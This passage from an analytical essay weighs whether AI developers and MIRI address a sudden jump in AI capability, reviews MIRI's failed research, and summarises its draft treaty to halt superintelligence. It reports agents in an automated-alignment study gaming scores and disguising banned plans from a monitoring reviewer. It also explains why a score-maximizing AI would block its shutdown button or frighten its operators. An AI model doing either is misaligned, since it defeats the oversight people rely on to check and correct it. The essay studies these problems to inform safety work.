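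That is very nearly the reply, and a developer's researcher disavows it here. His position is easier to argue with, because evidence that the jump is likely would give him a reason to change his plans, whatever MIRI's own research has achieved. Richard Ngo, who was the model for the same speaker and worked as a researcher at OpenAI at the time, tentatively put about 20% on Soares's view. That is a high probability for a developer to leave out of its plans if the outcome could be human extinction.

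### Having AI do the alignment research

Since 2022, OpenAI has planned for AI systems to do much of the alignment work. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its alignment effort, set a goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. A developer would align the first such researcher well enough to trust its work, have it help align a somewhat more capable successor, and repeat the process with each successor.

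*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the chain could break. The AI might sabotage the research. The AI and its human colleagues might fail to find a method for the next system, but know that they had failed. Or they might produce convincing research with errors that nobody spots, and go ahead believing that the next system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about the undetected errors. They argue that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy tasks, whose results are hard to check, and that both people and AIs will miss systematic mistakes in them.

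A sudden jump in capability would make each of these problems worse. Researchers can test a method on the current system and have some hope that it will carry over to a slightly more capable successor. But if the successor is far more capable, even a convincing result may mean very little, because they tested the method on the wrong kind of system. If the automated researcher itself jumps, it would become much better at research, but the developer would then be relying on a system whose own alignment is in doubt. Soares raises the same objection to the ELK reporter.

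OpenAI's 2022 plan depends on there being no sudden jump in capabilities, as a reader pointed out at the time. The plan doesn't give the automated researcher a special procedure for one. The most natural response would be for the developer to stop when its researchers had no method for aligning the next system. This works if the developer learns of the problem before training that system and is willing to wait.

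### What Anthropic's automated researchers can do

By August 2026 there was evidence about how well AI does this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, its fellows program and UC Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in smaller models. Researchers already knew how to measure these faults, which included deception, flattering the user, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

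Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper before seeing any score. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

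Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such tests for each fault. That mean is zero if any result is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's abilities in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

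The agents made progress on all ten faults. On each, their top method also beat the untrained model on a further test they had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven faults the people covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people had one attempt each with no chance to revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

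Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. In a few, it had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the study's reported best methods came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could do more harm.

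The experiment closest to the developers' plan used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated audit for all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, scores 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples to reach 65%.

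This result is impressive, but the two models were very close in ability. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of about seven weeks of progress at the index's recent pace. The experiment therefore shows very little about a successor that is suddenly far more capable.

Chen and colleagues don't discuss a sudden jump in the body of the paper, but they describe several limits that would matter in one. An agent improves a model by raising the model's score on a test, so it can't fix a fault that nobody has written a test for. Such faults include new ones and ones too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Some faults may also appear only after an AI has been working for days, which makes experiments slow. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

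One proposal for dealing with unknown faults is to train a model to predict what will go wrong in the next generation from what went wrong in earlier ones. This could be useful, but the model would learn from a history of gradual steps, so it is least likely to work when the next step is unlike the earlier ones.

The agents make the developers' usual testing and repair much faster and cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher. That would help a lot if Byrnes is right that the dangerous transition will take a couple of years, but much less if the transition happened within one training run and brought faults nobody had thought to test for.

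### Is the test too vague?

Christiano replied to Soares in the comments of the 2022 post that he couldn't tell what problem the ELK researchers were supposed to have missed. He thought Soares had a strong intuition about the hard part of alignment, but that it had never been tested against experiment or formal reasoning and was too imprecise to guide research.

He also denied that ARC ignored the possibility that abilities might come from outside the ordinary training process. For example, he said, a model might run its own internal search for good ideas, work out how to think better, or use new algorithms that had risks of their own. Patterns of thought might also compete inside it until the ones best at gaining influence took over. He said some of these were real problems, but none looked fatal to his approach. He mainly hoped that a model aligned so far would try to stay aligned as it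 changed, much as people who truly cared about spreading human DNA would have steered their culture towards that goal.

Wentworth objected that turning a vague worry into a precise problem may itself be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on problems they can already describe will never reach it. Christiano answered that he wanted examples, not formal definitions, and that nobody could point to an alignment strategy that got past all the ordinary difficulties and failed only because of a sharp left turn. He said existing strategies failed in more basic ways. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

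Another commenter describes the jump more concretely than Soares does. In this scenario, developers adjust a model, let it think, act and learn by itself for the equivalent of a billion seconds of experience, then adjust it again. The jump could happen between the two adjustments, when nobody is correcting the model. The ELK researchers had pictured a reporter that they could update after each small adjustment, so in this case their method might come too late.

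The Anthropic study contains a mild example of learning outside the training process. The five agents shared a forum where they could read one another's results and copy code. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a run on flattery, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. So about a quarter of their success came from building on shared notes, with no change to the agents' weights. This was a single run and nothing dangerous came of it, but it is the same kind of gain that Soares had in mind when he wrote about culture and textbooks.

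Christiano's criticism of Soares is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who makes the reply. If a sudden jump is too vague a case to judge ELK by, it is also too vague to support premise 2. If current strategies fail for more basic reasons, as Christiano thought, developers have a problem whether or not a jump comes.

### Is it impossible to pass?

Version (c) of the reply is that a test no plan could pass is a bad test. Three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, come close to this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The essay attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none testable on earlier ones.

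Barnett and colleagues use the example of a coworker who brings cookies to the office to answer the argument that friendly behavior fits many different goals. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but one could say the same of any act of kindness, and it's unreasonable to believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

They also reject the idea of a first critical try. They think a long period separates AI that is too weak to resist control from AI that could defeat humanity. They point to Microsoft, which governments couldn't easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar stage, when people will be able to watch for problems and correct them. Cars and planes became safer this way, and they say OpenAI used the same process to make its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

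Most of this argues for the continuity premise, and so against premise 1, but the complaint about evidence supports version (c). If good behavior in weaker systems never counts as evidence, no experiment on them can show that a plan would survive a jump. A company that learns by experiment would then be unable to pass the test in advance.

Soares's test is less demanding than that. A project passes if its success would solve the problem, and he said that several projects he expected to fail would pass, at least in part. Passing the harder version is also possible in principle. NASA couldn't rehearse the whole landing of its Curiosity rover on Earth, where the gravity and air are different, but the landing worked the first time in 2012. The engineers could rely on thoroughly tested physics. No comparable theory exists for the goals of AI systems, which is a reason for more basic research and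 for caution about building a system whose safety would depend on such a theory.

Yudkowsky answers the charge of unfalsifiability by arguing that an endpoint is often easier to predict than the steps on the way. That is true in some cases, such as a marble rolling in a bowl, where it is easy to predict the resting place but hard to predict the path. But people trust the prediction about the marble because they have seen many things roll downhill. Yudkowsky's prediction rests on a theory of how minds acquire goals, supported mainly by a contested comparison with evolution. His answer shows that a forecast can be reasonable without predicting the intermediate steps, but it doesn't give a skeptic much reason to accept this one.

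In material that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also address slow progress by imagining people who try to enslave young dragons. They say it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, since the adults would roast their masters either way. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how much the speed would matter. The point of the analogy is that extra time helps only if people can learn something from the young dragons about how the adults will behave. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 shows that developers can fix faults they can see in systems that can't resist. The two sides disagree about whether it also shows anything about systems that can.

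Chen and colleagues say that they didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A company could test this by taking a model that its automated researchers had repaired, training it on something unrelated until it was much more capable, and running the same audits again. If the repairs wore off, this would support Soares's claim that growing ability undoes safety training. If they held, this would be some evidence against his claim, though he could still say that the real jump would be different.

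## Did MIRI's own technical research address it?

For about ten years MIRI did technical research on how to align powerful AI, and much of it aimed at the difficulty that Soares later called the sharp left turn. None of it produced a method developers could use, as MIRI has said repeatedly since 2020.

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent several years building a community of people who cared about the problem, then made technical research its main work in 2013.

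### Agent foundations

Benja Fallenstein and Soares wrote MIRI's first technical agenda, published in 2014. The announcement, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, starts from the observation that humans shaped the world through intelligence rather than strength or speed. AI research will probably one day produce systems smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, and the agenda was about what people would need to understand before then.

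MIRI calls this work agent foundations. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In the simplest mathematical models, an agent stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game. It knows exactly what its inputs and outputs are, and nothing in the game can interfere with its thinking. A real AI is a physical object inside the world it reasons about. "Embedded Agency", by MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, describes the resulting puzzles.

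Soares (2018) explains in *2018 Update* that an embedded agent has no sharp boundary with its surroundings, is smaller than the world it has to model, must reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. Reasoning about itself is difficult in the way that drawing a complete map of a town from inside it is difficult, since the map would have to include itself, and the map drawn on that map.

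One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, addresses a related puzzle. If you ask someone for the billionth digit of pi, she might say there is a one in ten chance that it's a 7. That is a sensible answer, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from her beliefs. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the probability that it's a 7 should be 0 or 1. Logical induction showed how, in principle, a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved.

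This research doesn't help anyone build a safe AI, and Soares said it wasn't supposed to. He called its purpose "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone had worked out calculus or Newton's mechanics. Soares thought researchers' ideas of "optimization" and of "aiming" a system at a goal were still too muddled for the precision a very powerful AI would require.

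Soares was already worried about something close to a sharp left turn four years before he gave it that name, and he supported the worry by comparing training with natural selection. He also suspected that some difficulties appear only once an AI reasons about the real world. A chess program couldn't take over, however much computing power it had, because it reasons only about a board. But he couldn't say exactly what reasoning about the real world amounts to, or why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as an example and a chess program's model of a board doesn't. So MIRI was working on the right problem but hadn't yet managed to define it precisely.

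### Why corrigibility was hard

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including being switched off. Soares lists early statements of the problem of making an AI corrigible among MIRI's contributions. A simplified version of the problem shows why it is harder than it sounds.

Suppose an AI always takes the action with the highest expected score. Let *V* be the score it expects if it keeps running, *S* the score its designers give it for shutting down when somebody presses a button, and *p* the probability that somebody presses it. The AI's expected score is:

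(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *S*

If *S* is lower than *V*, the AI's expected score falls as *p* rises, so it has a reason to block the button. If *S* is higher than *V*, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its operators. Both reasons disappear only when *S* and *V* are exactly equal. If both are 10, for example, the expected score is 10 whatever the operators do.

A jump in capability would upset a balance that the designers set during testing. A much more capable system would expect to achieve more by carrying on, so *V* might rise to 1,000 while *S* stayed at 10. Even a 1% chance of shutdown would then lower the AI's expected utility by about 10 points, so it would again have a reason to interfere.

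The designers could instead define *S* so that it always matches *V*. The AI then has no reason to fight over the button, but it also has no reason to keep it working. This falls short of what the designers wanted, which was a system that would help people correct it. If maintaining the button takes any effort, or if the AI builds a successor and can save a little effort by leaving the button out, the AI will prefer to do without it.

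This reasoning applies to an AI that maximizes a score, and current models don't obviously work that way. They learn much of their behavior from human examples and may just pick up the habit of doing as they are told. MIRI expects that habit to break down as a system gets better at pursuing goals. Whether it would is the same dispute as the one about the sharp left turn. Yudkowsky has called some of MIRI's corrigibility papers failures, but he still thinks corrigibility would be much easier to train into a dangerously intelligent system than a full account of what humanity wants.

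### The research MIRI kept private

In 2017 MIRI started a more ambitious program to find an alternative to gradient descent, a way of producing capable AI that people could see into and aim from the beginning. Soares wrote that the researchers were building software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They weren't trying to match modern machine learning for speed or efficiency.

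If this had worked, it would have addressed the sudden jump fairly directly. Developers now infer what a model is aiming at from how it behaves, and a jump could make that inference worthless. Developers who had built the system out of parts they understood would know its aim in advance. But at least one developer would have had to give up gradient descent. MIRI at the time imagined a single very careful project, with a lead over its rivals, building an AI with only enough ability for a few tasks that would end the immediate danger. MIRI didn't think any existing project met its conditions.

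MIRI decided to keep most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it worried that a theory of how to align AI might also help people build it. Soares compared two older ideas. Publishing interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks the largest possible error, could never have sped up AI development. Although probability theory can't itself recognize a cat in a photograph, it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new insight will contribute to AI development in this way.

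Soares also gave more ordinary reasons for the secrecy. Researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas they might have to publish, and they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished notes. He thought most scientists did better to wait for Maxwell's equations than to read Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. But he expected the secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to attract recruits, harder for donors to judge the work, and less likely that researchers elsewhere would criticize it.

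In 2018 he wrote that none of the people involved expected the research to peter out soon, and that some hoped it would eventually offer a way to approach the whole list of basic alignment problems. He admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from anything the researchers could demonstrate.

Two years later he reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that the work was moving too slowly for how soon he thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported more mildly that there had been less concrete progress than expected.

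The failure didn't make MIRI's leaders more hopeful about other people's research. That is reasonable, because one group's failure doesn't improve another group's ideas. But it should make outsiders somewhat less confident in the leaders' judgment about which ideas are doomed, since the same judgment chose this program. Yudkowsky also doubted for years that neural networks would amount to much, and he has since admitted the mistake. A MIRI employee has answered that the case for danger never depended on which kind of AI came first. That may be so, but MIRI's choice of research did depend on it. MIRI had claimed only that the program had a chance, though, and it gave up after about three years and said so publicly.

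In 2020 MIRI named two other lines of research as the most interesting it had made public. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a permanent boundary between it and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false. That possibility is the main weakness of a safety proof that assumes one of the agent's hypotheses is true, like the proof a commenter offered Soares in 2022.

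Stuart Armstrong, then a MIRI research associate, argued that many problems in AI safety come down to how a system generalizes beyond the conditions of its training. He proposed updating the AI's goals at the same time as its picture of the world, so that a gain in ability would also change its alignment.

By 2022 he and his colleagues had tried a very small version on image classifiers. Each labeled picture showed a face with a word written on it that matched the expression, so a classifier could learn to go by either the word or the face. It then saw unlabeled pictures in which the two disagreed, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". It was supposed to detect that both rules fitted its training data and refer the choice to a person. Soares approved of the goal but couldn't see how the experiment would help anyone aim a far more capable system.

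### What MIRI's staff said in 2022

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post saying that MIRI hadn't solved alignment and at least knew that it hadn't. He thought survival so unlikely that people should aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity in the logarithm of the odds of survival:

dignity = log₂(*q* / (1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the probability that humanity survives. Raising *q* from 1% to 2% adds about one point, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, so a small improvement to terrible odds counts as much as a large improvement to even odds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have no reason to act unless someone gives them a plan that works.

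In the post, Yudkowsky also answers a question close to the reply. An imaginary reader asks whether she should act as if her favorite scheme will succeed, since everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says no, because people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If they make five independent assumptions, each 50% likely to be true, they are planning for a world with about a 3% chance of being real. This is a fair warning to a developer who thinks a jump is likely but plans for a world without one because they consider the other case hopeless. It applies less to Shah, who left the jump out of his plans because he thought it improbable.

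The date and the title led some readers to wonder how much of this was a joke, and whether MIRI had given up. Bensinger replied, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title and one answer at the end were jokes and the rest was sincere. He said MIRI had obviously not given up on reducing the danger. Its researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's gloom. Only five had answered a survey Bensinger ran a year earlier, and they estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

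In July 2022, Soares thought that the research MIRI was still supporting, including Garrabrant's and Kosoy's, was a real attempt at the hard part of alignment and might give people a somewhat better understanding of minds. But at the pace of the previous decade, he expected it to take a century to understand minds well enough to align one. He hoped that early breakthroughs might lead to others, or that fifty people might find something that three to six had missed.

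Adding researchers would probably speed up the work less than proportionally. Ten times as many researchers would turn a century into ten years only if the work divided perfectly, and Soares argued in 2018 that this kind of research has to happen largely in sequence, because some confusions can't clear up until others have. MIRI didn't expect to have that long. In the fall of 2023, it polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

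In December 2022, Bensinger said that MIRI had no organizational plan for solving alignment and explained how it chose what to support. MIRI knew of no research direction with the "significant amount of hope" it required before putting most of its effort into one. It considered several worth funding because they offered a "tiny scrap of hope". In the meantime, MIRI's researchers followed their own ideas, while Soares and Yudkowsky wrote up their views and watched for a more promising direction.

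The two standards make sense for a funder who thinks each agenda is unlikely to succeed and who should therefore give small amounts to many agendas rather than a large amount to one. They also mean that MIRI had no preferred method that developers were foolishly ignoring. If asked in 2022 which alignment agenda to adopt, its leaders would have said that none was good enough to rely on.

### From research to policy

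In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He said little progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) repeated in its April newsletter that it would keep supporting several technical programs, but that it had become more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier development for a very long time.

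One staff member disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. They said the organization should hire more people for experiments and help develop safety standards that regulators could use.

By the end of 2025 MIRI had little new alignment research to show. Around that time, a MIRI employee answering donors' questions on a forum said donations had paid for alignment papers in the past. More recent money had gone to a technical governance team's work and to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The employee said MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, but listed no alignment projects among them.

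### The missing account of the failure

Some people who take MIRI's warnings seriously complain that it never explained its failures in enough detail for anyone to learn from them. One forum commenter said that, for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI knows what it tried, what went wrong, or how. MIRI has written about its mistakes in general terms, and Yudkowsky has pointed to corrigibility papers that failed. But other researchers can't check the work itself, so they may repeat the same mistakes or trust MIRI's judgment without being able to test it.

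The MIRI employee, speaking personally, gave a partial answer. The employee said MIRI published no complete list of its projects and budgets because it wanted the freedom to try odd ideas with a small chance of success without justifying each at length, and it accepted that some donors would prefer to give elsewhere. Fear of helping AI developers was the reason for the closed research policy, but not for the missing list. The employee considered agent foundations a clear success, whose ideas became basic to discussions of agency in the wider field, and thought the later research push was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

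When asked for lessons, the employee said that projects need somebody with a clear and ambitious vision, that MIRI's estimates of its chances seemed fairly accurate, and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. The employee apologized that this was "sort of useless". The answer is thin, and it leaves unclear which of Soares's three possible causes was responsible.

The reason MIRI's private research failed matters to other researchers. If MIRI's team carried out a good idea badly, somebody else should try it. If the theory was wrong, nobody should build on it, and if the subject was too hard, the failure is evidence about alignment in general. Without a fuller account, the research only weakly supports MIRI's claim that alignment is hard, because the failure fits all three explanations. Soares's argument that unfinished insights might be dangerous is a real reason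 for caution, but it is harder to apply to the parts MIRI had concluded didn't work. MIRI could have described what went wrong without giving away whatever still seemed promising.

### How far "MIRI's included" is true

Premise 2 is correct that nothing MIRI produced would let a developer keep an AI aligned through a sudden jump in capability. MIRI's leaders have said this, so developers don't need to prove it.

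The word "agenda" is slightly misleading, though. Since 2020 MIRI has had no alignment program that its leaders believed in enough to make it the organization's main work, and in 2022 it said it had no such plan. So by then MIRI was not offering a rival to the developers' plans that the premise could rule out.

The premise is also misleading if it means that MIRI, like the developers, left out sudden capability jumps. Google DeepMind's plan assumes that no large jump will come, while MIRI's research sought an understanding that would still hold after one, but never achieved it. Agent foundations at least partly passes Soares's test, which asks what would follow if a project succeeded. However, Soares is judging his own side, and he claimed only that success would shed some light on the problem. Outsiders know little about the private program beyond MIRI's description of its aims.

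MIRI also didn't show that the problem has no solution. In 2020, 2022 and 2024 its staff gave much the same reason for losing hope, that the research was too slow for the time they thought was left. That time depends partly on how fast frontier developers choose to go.

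## What does MIRI propose in place of an alignment agenda?

MIRI proposes that governments agree to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses humans in every mental ability, including scientific and military ones. The proposal doesn't include a method for aligning such a system.

By January 2024 MIRI had three objectives. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, partly to make it easier for others to discuss. The third was research, including some alignment research. MIRI thought the policy work was unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of.

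The public's reaction to MIRI's warnings in 2023 had encouraged it. Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a Senate forum that year by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

In May 2024 MIRI said more bluntly that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. It worried that lawmakers would bargain a strong bill down into a weak one, as they do with most bills, and thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. So its staff decided to say exactly what they believed, although several people had advised them to be more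 diplomatic. In the meantime they asked governments and companies to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects if they ever decide to. MIRI still thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built superintelligence.

### From the danger to a worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. MIRI staff explain the reasoning in *The Problem*, a separate essay published the same year.

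MIRI's argument begins with the claim that nothing will keep AI at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A company can often give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of the human brain because it can widen only so far before it interferes with walking. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

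MIRI then argues that an AI able to finish long and difficult projects will have to pursue goals persistently. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. Like Soares, MIRI expects such an AI to resist being switched off and to pursue a goal that its developers didn't choose. The AI wouldn't have to be hostile to people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals.

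MIRI thinks humans would lose the resulting contest. It pictures superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. They would do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week, though they would still have to wait for some experiments.

If all this is right, it doesn't matter who builds the system. Governments usually race because they fear a rival will have a weapon first, but here the winner would die with everybody else. A cautious country also couldn't protect itself by stopping alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, another country would probably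 catch up in a couple of years. The four of them work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and their report contains the team's draft agreement for an international halt.

MIRI rejects several milder policies. It doesn't think humanity would survive waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a system too powerful to control. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes a later halt harder, because companies would install more chips in more places and governments might build secret facilities. Once somebody had trained a system dangerous merely to run, inspectors would have to police everyday use as well as training.

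MIRI thinks a crash program for alignment, such as the one Aschenbrenner wanted, would fail because very few people can tell a sound alignment method from a fatal one. Whoever ran the program would have to find those few among many experts with strong reasons to oversell their own ideas, and might have to begin by rejecting every proposal. Scher and colleagues grant that having AI do the alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But they warn that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. They also don't think better defenses would be enough, because some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against.

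Only part of this case depends on a sudden jump in capability. Waiting is most dangerous if one training run can take AI from harmless to uncontrollable, and would be easier to defend if the continuity premise were true. But even if progress were gradual, chips would keep spreading and a country that stopped alone would still lose its lead.

The case for some kind of halt also doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and forcefully. Scher and colleagues argue from a chance of about 10%, which they say many experts accept. They point out that the nuclear industry already takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good argument for doing something drastic, but a weaker one for this particular agreement, since somebody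 who accepts 10% might prefer a less burdensome policy that removed most of the risk.

### What the draft would ban and allow

In November 2025, the team published its draft agreement, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The change from "treaty" to "agreement" is mostly rhetorical, but the team also made large changes to who would run the agreement.

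Under the draft agreement, each country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft limits the computing used in a training run. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

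The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

| Computing in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

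These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would have outlawed it. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. The drafters set the limits below the level at which they expected danger, partly to allow for methods that get more out of the same computing. Old models need a separate limit because anyone can download many of them. Governments could not recall every copy, but they could stop people from retraining the models on a large scale.

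Before a training run in the middle band, a developer would give the authorities its code, an estimate of the computing required, and supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that it used only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities.

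Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI models. It also encourages specialized research, such as on medical diagnosis or industrial automation, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical staff could exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and some of these could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Factories could keep making AI chips.

The permission to keep running old models is now harder to justify. In August 2025, the drafters thought it wasn't obvious that running existing AIs could contribute much to building superintelligence. They also said that if an AI could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures. By that reasoning, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic means that an agreement signed today would probably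 need rules on how people use the strongest existing models.

### Finding and watching the chips

The agreement mainly controls hardware because software is easy to copy and hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, which requires machines that only ASML produces. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

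Countries would also have to find the chips that already exist. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which explains the draft for general readers, says 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. The limit is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats as clearly safe.

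The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because a small cluster needs a very long time to do a large run:

time = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × FLOP per second for each chip)

The drafters assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in practice. At that rate, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The drafters suggest registering the largest clusters first because these would reach a forbidden scale soonest and are the easiest to find.

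| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this timetable, the authorities would register most clusters before their owners could finish a forbidden run. But the timetable doesn't match the agreement's text, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all clusters above the limit.

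A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so it needs heavy transmission lines visible in satellite photographs. Aluminum smelters use comparable amounts of power, so the drafters suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has become a secret data center. For smaller clusters, investigators would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

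Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. They could watch in person or with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow down the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so operators with slow connections could serve customers but not train large models. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch off the chips. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely.

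The drafters would prefer chips that enforce the rules themselves, which would require fewer inspectors. They estimate that developing mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable government would take another two to five years.

### Why the draft restricts research

Limits on chips and training wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. To keep the same control, the authorities would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate:

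limit after *n* years = 16 / 3ⁿ

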